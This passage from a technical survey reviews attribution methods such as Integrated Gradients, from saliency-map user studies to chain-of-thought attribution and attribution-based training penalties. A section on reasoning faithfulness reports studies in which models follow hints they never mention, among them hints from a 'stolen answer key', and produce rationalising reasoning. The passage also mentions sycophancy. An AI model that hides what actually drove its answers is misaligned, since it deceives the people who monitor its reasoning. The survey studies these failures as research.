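People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Among those whose maps had 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who had perfect maps. This is a problem for studies that collect only subjective ratings, which measure plausibility. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, asked 65 graduate students to rate whether plain gradient maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification.

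Results with real image classifiers have been mixed. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran experiments with 1,150 people and found that the benefit of attribution maps varied widely across three scenarios. Baer and colleagues note that these experiments showed no clear link between a map's measured faithfulness and people's ability to predict the classifier.

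*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a design of this kind with two useful control groups, one that saw no explanation and one that saw a map of visually striking areas, made without the classifier. People who saw these maps made worse predictions than people who saw none. Clark and colleagues found that attribution maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, so attribution maps may sometimes make people's predictions worse too.

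*CoAX* (2026) recorded how people reason from attributions shown as bars. Participants estimated the sum of the bars, often by looking only at the largest ones, and used it to predict the label. This is a sensible way to read complete attributions, because they sum to the change in output from the baseline. But AND, OR and the average have the same bars, so people can't tell from the bars which rule the model uses.

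### Finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers relied on a spurious cue, and half the conditions included a warning about possible spurious cues. The attribution maps came from SmoothGrad, not IG. The table gives the median ratings.

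| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the flawed model. With a warning, only concept scores did, and these measure reliance on concepts that the user has named in advance. The maps still helped somewhat. People who saw them gave the flawed model a median rating of 3 and the sound model a 4, with or without a warning. Without the maps, both models had a median of 4 when there was no warning, and when there was one, the flawed model had a 4 and the sound model a 3. The maps seem to have made people less confident in the flawed model, but not sure enough to reject it.

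*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations, and it proposes a way to score the methods. A method can score well by producing different maps for sound and flawed models, even if a person does not know which difference to look for.

### Maps in the clinic

The most direct evidence on IG comes from a study of doctors. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. They worked without help, with the model's predicted grades, or with the grades and an IG heatmap. The table shows how well they detected moderate or worse disease.

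| Help | Sensitivity (diseased eyes detected) | Specificity (other eyes cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the grades. Across all levels of disease, grades with heatmaps made doctors more accurate for patients who had the disease but less accurate for patients who didn't. This may be because a heatmap draws attention to some part of a healthy eye, where a doctor looking for a problem might think there is one.

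*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) gives another account of the work, based on nine doctors and 1,804 images. Heatmaps helped most when the model was uncertain about a diseased eye, when the image was poor, or when doctors often missed the relevant sign, such as scars from laser treatment. For diseased eyes, doctors chose the exact grade 56.9% of the time when they saw only the model's grades and 61.5% when they also saw heatmaps. A heatmap can help here by pointing to a scar, whether or not the scar was the model's reason.

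*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger benefit from Grad-CAM maps. Three radiologists' accuracy on 912 images rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But they read every image first without the map and then with it, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the image twice. A randomised design would have separated the effect of the map from the effect of the order.

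### Maps as a source of hypotheses

The strongest case for saliency maps is that they can suggest hypotheses, which other evidence can then test. This use doesn't depend on the whole inference from score to reason. Sundararajan and colleagues found the flaw in the molecule network this way, when suspicious scores led them to examine its architecture.

Comparing many maps can make this search more systematic. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps and looks for unusual clusters. SpRAy helped researchers discover that a classifier was using photographers' watermarks to recognise horses. A person still has to judge whether an unusual cluster reflects a legitimate strategy or a shortcut.

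Clark and colleagues' results weaken the watermark example, because a map may highlight a watermark even when the network hasn't learned to use it. They don't weaken the general approach, provided that someone tests whether the network uses the highlighted region. In their experiment, accuracy fell sharply when they changed how often each animal had a watermark, which showed that the network was relying on the watermark. The maps alone could not have established this.

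Adebayo and colleagues likewise conclude that attributions can help confirm that a model relies on a visible cue the user already suspects. The user has to choose an input that contains the cue and explain the output for the class associated with it. Even then, a follow-up test is needed, because the attributions in their study gave false alarms for the tag.

How useful maps are for this purpose depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A false alarm leads to one extra test, but a missed cue can do much more harm because nothing prompts anyone to run the test. Maps are most likely to miss cues that are absent from the picture, cancel out as in XOR, or have no clear outline. Adebayo and colleagues gave an example of the last kind, a blurred background, which was hard to detect with every attribution method they tried.

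## Attribution over a language model's written reasoning

When a language model reasons in writing, it produces much of its own input, because each token it generates depends on the prompt and everything it has written so far. Attributions for the final answer can therefore score the model's own sentences as well as the user's.

Whether the written reasoning influenced the answer is a separate question from whether it states what influenced the answer. A model could write out a correct calculation and then produce an answer that doesn't depend on it. Its answer could also follow closely from written reasoning that was shaped by a remark in the prompt but never mentions that remark.

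### Direct and indirect influence

Suppose a user asks what a shop will earn from 3 boxes of 4 pens if it loses 2 of the pens and sells the rest for $5 each. The model writes:

1. 3 × 4 = 12 pens.
2. 12 − 2 = 10 pens.
3. 10 × 5 = 50, so the answer is $50.

If we change "3 boxes" to "4 boxes" but leave steps 1 and 2 as they are, the model will probably still answer $50, because step 3 needs only the 10 from step 2 and the price. If we let the model write the steps again, it will get 16 in step 1, 14 in step 2 and $70 as the answer. The number of boxes has a large influence on the answer, but mostly indirectly, through the earlier steps.

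Attribution methods usually keep the model's written reasoning fixed. They still capture some of the prompt's indirect influence, because the model's internal activity at steps 1 and 2 also depends on the prompt. But IG can't account for the words the model would have written if the prompt had been different, so "3 boxes" may score close to zero.

One remedy is to score every step and chain the results. Suppose the direct scores, rescaled to sum to 1 for each step, are as follows.

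| Influence on | Boxes and pens per box | Lost pens | Price | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Step 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | |
| Step 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

The boxes have a direct influence of 0.1 on step 3 and an indirect influence of 1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, for a total of 0.52. The lost pens have only an indirect influence of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so their score would be zero if we counted only direct influence. The price has a total of 0.2, so the three parts of the prompt sum to 1.

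Chaining can also count the same influence more than once. Step 1 has a total influence of 0.42 on step 3, and step 2 has 0.7. Adding these to the prompt's 1 gives 2.12, because the sum counts the 12 pens in the prompt, in step 1 and in step 2.

### Scoring the answer directly

Early work computed attributions only for the model's answer. *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts whose worked examples included reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only answers. The study used three models with 1.5 to 6 billion parameters and 50 questions from each of four datasets, and scored the important words in each question with two simple gradient methods.

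With GPT-J, the largest model, the important words scored lower when the model wrote out its reasoning, for every dataset and method. The scores also varied less when the researchers reworded the question or sampled a new response. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model has to spread its attention over more tokens. Another explanation, based on the pens example, is that the question affects the answer through the written steps, and direct scores miss part of this effect.

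The lower variation is hard to interpret, since smaller scores tend to vary less anyway. Reasoning also did not make these small models more accurate, except on film reviews, so the results may not apply to models that benefit from it.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) includes a comparison with IG. The paper uses the influence of reasoning steps on one another to pick out a core set of steps, with smaller sets counted as better. IG's sets were slightly smaller than those from the plain gradient or gradient times input, but took much more computation. IG used only five integration steps, so the comparison doesn't show how well IG would do with an accurate integral.

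### Attribution graphs

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* turns the chaining in the pens example into a general method, CAGE. It takes the scores from any attribution method, sets negative ones to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1 for each generated sentence. If $A$ is the resulting table, with one row for each sentence receiving influence, the total influence is

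$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

$A$ holds the direct influence, $A^2$ the influence through one intermediate sentence, and $A^3$ the influence through two. The sum has finitely many nonzero terms because no sentence can influence an earlier one. In the example, the boxes get 0.1 from $A$ and 0.42 from $A^3$.

The paper tests CAGE with five attribution methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test uses arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. It measures coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences whose attribution is between 50% and 150% of an equal share. The table shows the results for IG and for a method that erases one sentence at a time.

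| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, direct | 0.551 | 0.160 | 0.382 | 0.582 |
| IG with CAGE | 0.635 | 0.151 | 0.414 | 0.580 |
| Erasure, direct | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
| Erasure with CAGE | 0.420 | 0.437 | 0.442 | 0.425 |

CAGE raised coverage by 40% on average across all five methods, and by up to 134%, but it raised IG's coverage only a little and slightly lowered it on two models. IG used only 20 integration steps, so numerical errors may have limited the benefit.

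Coverage is also a questionable target, because a model doesn't have to rely equally on every relevant sentence. In the pens example, an equal share is 1/3 and the upper limit is 0.5, so the boxes' share of 0.52 is just too high. The chained scores would therefore get a coverage of only 2/3 even if they were exactly right.

Deletion tests provide better evidence. CAGE improved all 40 results on the arithmetic problems, by 16% on average. It also improved all 40 main results on two other datasets, one of multi-step questions and one of fact retrieval, by 11% on average. IG improved in every case, though often by less than the other methods. One of those methods, ReAGent, replaces words with another model's guesses. For Qwen 8B on arithmetic, CAGE lowered IG's deletion score (lower is better) from 0.204 to 0.196 and ReAGent's from 0.202 to 0.149.

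After rescaling, the scores for the last step would sum to 1 even if the model had memorised the answer and hardly used its reasoning. CAGE's scores therefore show how the influence was divided, but not how much there was. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any sentence that counted against the answer. The paper's justification is that negative scores would cancel others and keep changing sign along the chains.

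### Removing steps one at a time

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure influence by deleting text. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one sentence or step at a time and measures how much this lowers the log-probability that the model gives to each later step as originally written. A linear model then scores each earlier step for its effect on each later one. With single removals, the score is the measured drop.

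The researchers tested four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on five datasets. They compared AttriCoT with asking a language model to rank the steps, and with Thought Anchors, which masks sentences and measures the change in the model's predictions for all possible next tokens. They did not compare it with IG. For each method, they removed up to 20% of the earlier steps, starting with the highest-scored, and measured the fall in log-probability.

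On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT beat the stronger version of Thought Anchors by 3% to 19%, depending on the model, and the best prompting method by 41% to 131%. The paper's summary gives gains of up to 15–30% and 70–165%, but the full results show smaller ones over the strongest version of each rival. On logic puzzles, AttriCoT and Thought Anchors were nearly tied, with Thought Anchors slightly ahead for one model.

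This test favours AttriCoT because AttriCoT computes its scores the same way, by removing steps and measuring log-probability. When the test removes a single step, no other method can score higher, because AttriCoT's top-ranked step is the one whose removal causes the largest drop.

Repetition is a harder problem. If a model writes "10 pens" twice, deleting either copy changes little, so both may score close to zero. A version of AttriCoT that uses more compute also removes random pairs of steps. But 50 steps form 1,225 pairs, and it would test only 50 of them, so the chance of removing both copies together would be about 4%.

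AttriCoT's scores also measure direct influence, because the remaining text stays fixed. "3 boxes" would score high for step 1 and low for step 3. To measure the full effect on the answer, we would have to let the model rewrite its reasoning many times, which Wei and colleagues avoid because it takes too much computation.

### Scoring the whole response

Another way to capture the role of the boxes is to explain the whole response instead of only the answer. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Masking "3 boxes" makes "3 × 4 = 12" less likely, so the boxes get credit even if step 3 doesn't change. But the total also includes wording, so an instruction to answer in French would get a high score even if it had no effect on the calculation.

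*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this total by running the model twice, once with the original prompt and once with the tokens of interest replaced by an end-of-text token. For each operation in the network, it divides the change in output by the change in input, and passes these ratios backwards to the prompt. The scores sum to the change in log-probability, as IG's would with the same baseline.

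For the first section's example function, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with $x$ going from 0 to 2, DeltaTrace's ratio is 0.5 and its score is 1, the same as IG's but without integration steps. DeepLIFT uses similar ratios and fails implementation invariance, so DeltaTrace probably fails it too.

The researchers tested DeltaTrace with Qwen3-8B on 1,243 retrieval and reasoning examples. It had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks against six other methods, which did not include IG. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, DeltaTrace scored 0.232 and the next best method, FlashTrace, scored 0.349 (lower is better).

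Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, study models that reason about images. Their method, VTRACE, estimates direct influence from the model's attention, then adds up the influence along all paths with almost the same formula as CAGE. In one example, an officer's cap was important evidence that influenced the response through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

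VTRACE also has to put image and text scores on a common scale. It masks the image alone, the text alone and both together, then averages each one's effect over the two possible masking orders. Suppose the log-probability falls by 4 with the image masked, 6 with the text masked and 8 with both masked. Masking the image then lowers it by 4 if done first and by 8 − 6 = 2 if done second, so the image scores 3. The same calculation gives the text 5.

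On six visual reasoning benchmarks, VTRACE improved the average insertion score by 7.1% and the deletion score by 18.0% when it ranked image and text tokens together. The seven competing methods did not include IG. Without the indirect paths, VTRACE's insertion score fell from 0.610 to 0.470 and its deletion score worsened from 0.187 to 0.273. Removing any other component had a smaller effect, which is good evidence that direct scores miss a lot.

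The tests of DeltaTrace and VTRACE keep the original response fixed while masking parts of the input. They measure how strongly the input supports the text the model wrote, but can't show whether the model would have reached a different answer without that input.

### Whether the reasoning influenced the answer

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by putting an error into one step of the reasoning, cutting off everything after it, and measuring the model's margin. The margin is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and the best alternative. They reported the percentage by which the margin falls, so a fall from 4 to 1 gives 75, and a rise from 4 to 6 gives −50.

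On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both scored above 96, so their answers depended heavily on the reasoning. On a set of logic problems, Llama scored 84.3 and DeepSeek 20.6. Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 on these problems, although it answered 99% of them correctly.

Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning was a rationalisation and not a cause of its answers. But a negative result doesn't mean the reasoning had no influence. Gemma became more confident in the right answer when the researchers corrupted the reasoning, so the original text may have been lowering its confidence. Cutting off the later steps could also have caused some of the change.

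Reasoning can also carry an influence that it never mentions. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave models hints such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They studied cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the hint and the reasoning written in response to it. Averaged over questions, the two effects are

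$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

For example, suppose the probability is 0.1 without the hint, 0.3 if we add only the hint, and 0.5 if we swap in only the reasoning. The direct effect is 0.2 and the indirect effect is 0.4. If making both changes raises the probability to 0.9, the total effect is 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 comes from their interaction.

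The professor hint had an indirect effect reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. A metadata tag containing the answer acted mostly directly, while black squares marking the answer acted mostly through the reasoning. Scoring the final answer directly could therefore miss much of the squares' influence.

### Whether the reasoning states what influenced the answer

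*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often models acknowledge such hints. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. The table compares two ways of judging whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then a panel of models |
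|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases overall, and in between 39.7% and 89.9% for individual models. The two methods differ so much on the professor hint partly because the keyword search counts any mention, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Both methods found many omissions, but the rate depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement.

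A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but answers may omit the hint simply because they are short.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an omission may make reasoning incomplete without making it unfaithful. When they sampled 16 responses per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one model. This is weaker support than it seems, because a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its responses would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16. A person monitoring a model usually sees only one response. The judge model was also unreliable, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real.

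Asking the model afterwards doesn't reliably show what influenced its answer either. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, found that 11 models mentioned hints in only 20.7% of ordinary trials but confirmed seeing them in 99.4% when asked. The 20.7% includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, so it doesn't show how often hints influenced answers without being mentioned. The follow-up question may have prompted the models to say yes. In a separate test, models instructed to look for hints reported them in 68.2% of trials that contained none.

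Attribution can check a model's written reasoning without relying on the model's own account. If the words about the professor score high and the reasoning never mentions them, a person knows what to investigate. The score alone can't show that the hint changed the answer, because a hint that raised the probability of an answer the model already favored from 0.6 to 0.9 would also score high. Running the model again without the hint can show whether the answer changes, which is how Young identified the influenced cases. Attribution is more useful when nobody knows which part of the prompt to remove.

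One of Young's hints reordered the options so that the wrong answer always came first, so the hint had no words of its own to score. IG could reveal the hint only to someone who already suspected it and chose the baseline accordingly, as with the missing patch in the sheep photographs.

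## Attributions in prompts, losses and data selection

Attributions can reveal a flaw in a model, such as a comment filter that reacts to the word "gay". Researchers have also tried using them to fix such flaws. The simplest way is to put the highest-scored words in a prompt. Other methods add a penalty based on attributions to the training loss, or use attributions to select which parts of a text a model learns from.

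### Keywords in a prompt

Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, designed AMPLIFY to improve a large language model's answers without retraining it. It builds a prompt in four steps:

1. Choose a small proxy model, such as GPT-2 or BERT, because gradients of a model like GPT-3 are expensive and users often have no access to them.
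2. Find practice questions that the large model gets wrong, and keep those on which the proxy most strongly prefers a wrong answer.
3. Compute the proxy's attributions for the right answer, and take the five highest-scored words.
4. Write a prompt that gives each question, a sentence naming those words as important clues, and the right answer. The new question goes at the end.

The default score is gradient times input, which is IG with a baseline of zeros and a single step.

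On seven tasks, including sarcasm detection and common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 averaged 60.8% with plain examples, 62.9% with human-written reasoning and 72.7% with AMPLIFY. On school mathematics, AMPLIFY scored 27.4%, higher than plain examples (22.7%) but far lower than human-written reasoning (43.5%).

Most of the gain on the seven tasks seems to come from the choice of examples. When Krishna and colleagues chose examples at random and kept the keywords, GPT-3.5 averaged 62.0%, only 1.2 points more than with plain examples. Their comparisons don't include a prompt with the selected examples and no keywords, which would separate the two effects.

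The keywords also explain GPT-2, a model that could barely do the tasks. Even after fine-tuning, it answered only 29.1% of the common-sense questions correctly (guessing gives 20%) and 47.2% of the sarcasm questions (guessing gives 50%). Choosing the examples with the most faithful explanations lowered GPT-3.5's average from 72.7% to 69.7%. So a keyword can help in a prompt even if it doesn't explain much about either model.

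*Self-AMPLIFY* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) took attribution scores from the same model that was being prompted, and compared the resulting keywords with random words. Over ten runs on five datasets, Mistral-7B averaged 57.5% and 57.7% with keywords from two attribution methods and 54.6% with random words, so the choice of words matters somewhat. But Mistral did just as well, at 57.6%, when it was simply asked to name the keywords, which requires no gradients.

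### How an attribution penalty works

Suppose two features always have equal values in the training data, and the correct output is that value. Every linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits the data perfectly, so the task gives no reason to prefer one over another. If we know that $x_2$ is a shortcut that will fail later, we can add a penalty on its attribution. The general form is

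$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \big(a_i(\theta) - t_i\big)^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, $t_i$ is the value we want it to have, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a target of 0 for $x_2$ and no target for $x_1$, the best model is the one with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$.

Training on this loss requires its derivative with respect to each weight. An attribution already contains the derivative of the output with respect to a feature, so the derivative of the penalty contains a second derivative, $\partial^2 F/\partial\theta\,\partial x_i$. For example, if $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ and $wx$ is positive, the derivative with respect to $x$ is $w$. Penalising its square, $w^2$, gives a derivative of $2w$ with respect to $w$, so gradient descent pushes $w$ towards 0.

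ReLU networks allow this even though their second derivatives with respect to the features alone are zero, because the slope with respect to a feature still depends on the weights. Software runs a second backward pass through the calculation of the first, a technique known as double backpropagation, so it doesn't have to build the full table of mixed derivatives.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised plain gradients. A person marks the features that shouldn't matter by setting $A_{nd} = 1$ for feature $d$ of example $n$, and the loss gains the term

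$$\lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The target is always 0, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant feature should be.

Their main test used the original version of Decoy MNIST, in which the patch is in a random corner and its shade matches the digit only in the training images. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right. Adding a penalty on the patch raised accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained and tested on digits without patches. This is strong evidence because it comes from the network's answers rather than its maps.

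A validation set usually contains the same shortcut as the training set, so you can't use it to choose the penalty's weight, $\lambda_1$. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the task loss are similar in size. The method may need few annotations. On small artificial images that two different rules could classify, annotating 50 images, 0.2% of the data, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, as long as every training batch included annotated images.

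When nobody knows which features to mark, the researchers train a network, mark the features where its gradients are largest, and train another network that has to avoid them. Repeating this produces several networks that rely on different features, and an expert can choose between them. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to overcome the patch.

If the output has saturated, a gradient penalty can miss a feature that the network relies on, because the gradient is close to 0. A penalty on IG would detect the feature.

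### Penalties on Integrated Gradients

An IG penalty with 50 steps requires 50 gradients per example, and training must differentiate through all of them. In Liu and Avci's *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019), this raised the training time of a small text classifier from 1 minute to 30 minutes. With 10 steps, training took 6 minutes. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) instead uses expected gradients with only a few random draws per batch, and the estimate improves over many training steps.

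Liu and Avci trained a classifier to detect toxic Wikipedia comments. An ordinary version gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. Setting a target of 0 for the IG scores of a list of identity terms changed the probabilities to 0.141 and 0.144.

The table compares this to replacing every identity term with the same token. Template sentences, such as "I hate" or "I am" followed by an identity term, test whether the classifier treats the terms alike. Each gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each term's error rate and the overall rate.

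| Training | Accuracy on real comments | AUC on templates | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Identity terms replaced | 93.9% | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IG penalty | 95.8% | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The penalty almost eliminated the gaps without lowering accuracy. Its main drawback is that the classifier also ignores an identity term when someone uses it as an insult. The method also depends on a person listing the right terms.

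In a second experiment, they set a target of 1 for known toxic words. This improved accuracy when the classifier had only 1% or 5% of the training data, but the advantage shrank with more data, because the classifier then learned to use those words without help. The target is awkward when a comment contains two toxic words, because IG scores sum to the change in a probability, which can't exceed 1. If both words reach the target, the scores for the rest of the comment must sum to −1 or lower.

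The targets can also come from another model. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains small text classifiers so that their IG scores match a target map. A map taken from an earlier version of the same classifier would pass on that version's biases. LIME maps from a large language model favour words shared by similar classes. For example, "alarm" occurs in requests to set an alarm and to check one, so "check" is more useful for telling them apart. The method therefore gives the language model the full list of classes before masking words to see which ones matter. It then combines these scores with LIME and IG scores.

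In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) mask the features with the smallest gradients at each training step and penalise any difference between the outputs for the masked and the full input. This requires no target attributions. It also avoids second derivatives, because the gradients only decide what to mask and training doesn't differentiate through them. An epoch on a standard image dataset took 75 seconds, compared with 24 with ordinary training.

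After this training, removing the words with the highest IG scores lowered a film-review classifier's prediction by 0.306, compared with 0.265 after ordinary training. On a fact-checking dataset, the drop barely changed, from 0.008 to 0.009. The method makes a model depend more clearly on whatever it already uses, which could be a shortcut.

### Equal explanations for different groups

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, use an IG penalty to make a model's explanations consistent across groups, such as men and women. For each person, they compute IG from two baselines. One is the average member of the first group with the same true label as that person, and the other is the average member of the second group with that label. They rescale both sets of scores to the same overall size and penalise the distance between them:

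$$V(x; y) \propto \big\lVert \widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}(x; b_{y,0}) - \widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}(x; b_{y,1}) \big\rVert_2 ,$$

where $b_{y,g}$ is the average for label $y$ and group $g$. Their full method, FairX, also penalises differences between the groups' error rates. It uses 8 or 16 integration steps and makes training slower by about that factor.

The table compares FairX with ordinary training on four datasets. Disparity is the average of $V$, and the error gap is the sum of the groups' differences in true and false positive rates.

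| Dataset | Disparity, ordinary | Disparity, FairX | F1, ordinary | F1, FairX | Error gap, ordinary | Error gap, FairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 | 0.066 | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0.120 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Adult (income) | 0.191 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.676 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.538 | 0.534 | 0.076 | 0.062 |

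Disparity fell by two thirds or more with almost no change in F1. But training minimised disparity directly, so its fall shows that the optimisation worked, not that the model became fairer. The error gap, a more independent measure, fell sharply only on German Credit, where the separate penalty on error rates may be responsible. The COMPAS figures are also inconsistent. Ordinary training had a disparity of 0.193 in the first experiment but 0.030 in a second on the same data. In the second, the IG penalty alone lowered disparity only to 0.028, and both penalties together lowered it to 0.023.

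The disparity can be nonzero even when a model applies the same formula to everyone. Suppose a credit model adds income and savings, and an applicant has 3 units of income and 1 of savings. The average comparable applicant has no savings in either group, but has 1 unit of income in the first group and 2 in the second. With these averages as baselines, IG gives income and savings scores of (2, 1) for the first group and (1, 1) for the second, so income's share falls from two thirds to half.

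In any linear model, the two scores for feature $j$ differ by $w_j(b_{y,1,j} - b_{y,0,j})$ before rescaling. The penalty therefore discourages the model from using features whose averages differ between the groups. That can be a sensible goal, since such features may stand in for group membership, but it isn't the same as reasoning consistently about both groups.

A more direct approach finds where a network represents group membership and penalises that representation's influence on the output. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) adds the average of $\nu(z, v)^2$ to the loss, where $z$ is a layer's activity, $v$ is the direction that represents a concept such as gender, and $\nu$ is the output's attribution to that direction. With this penalty, a network that screens job applicants can still represent gender, as long as its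 scores don't depend on it.

They tested this on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, which created the same ambiguity as the two equal features. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose to about the highest level possible. In language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a similar penalty reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, without changing the training data.

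### Choosing which reasoning to learn from

Wang and colleagues use IG to decide which parts of a long chain of thought a model should imitate. Ordinary fine-tuning trains on every token, including repetitions and abandoned attempts. Their method first splits the text wherever a new paragraph starts with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". It then computes each token's IG score for the correct answer, typically with the padding token as the baseline, and uses 50 steps. A segment $S$ of $N$ tokens $o_n$ gets two measures:

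$$\mathrm{Strength}(S) = \frac{\sum_n |\mathrm{IG}(o_n)|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \mathrm{Consistency}(S) = \frac{\left|\sum_n \mathrm{IG}(o_n)\right|}{\sum_n |\mathrm{IG}(o_n)|}.$$

The method ranks the segments by strength and keeps the smallest top group that accounts for 70% of the total. It then drops every segment in this group with a consistency above 0.8. For example, token scores of (0.3, −0.2, 0.2, −0.1) give a strength of 0.4 and a consistency of 0.25. Scores of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) give the same strength but a consistency of 1, so the method would drop that segment. It always keeps the first and last segments, which set up the problem and state the answer.

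The training loss is then

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q),$$

where $q$ is the question and $I_t$ is 1 for tokens in the chosen segments and 0 for all others. The model still reads the other segments as context but doesn't learn to write them.

The researchers chose IG over deleting one segment at a time because later text often makes up for the missing segment. IG fades in all the segments of the trace together, so two copies of the same fact can share the credit, like the two features of the OR function. But fifty steps may be too few, given how many Wang and Atanasova needed.

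The training data were reasoning traces for 817 mathematics questions. All the scores came from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, even when the researchers trained a different model. Scoring the traces took about 7 GPU-hours, compared with 8 for fine-tuning the 7B model. The table shows average results on six mathematics and science tests after training on full traces or on the chosen segments. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, while sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

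| Model | Greedy accuracy, full → selected | Change in length | Sampling accuracy, full → selected | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.8% → 46.9% | −18.2% | 50.9% → 51.7% | −6.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.1% → 64.5% | −12.3% | 65.5% → 65.8% | −2.8% |
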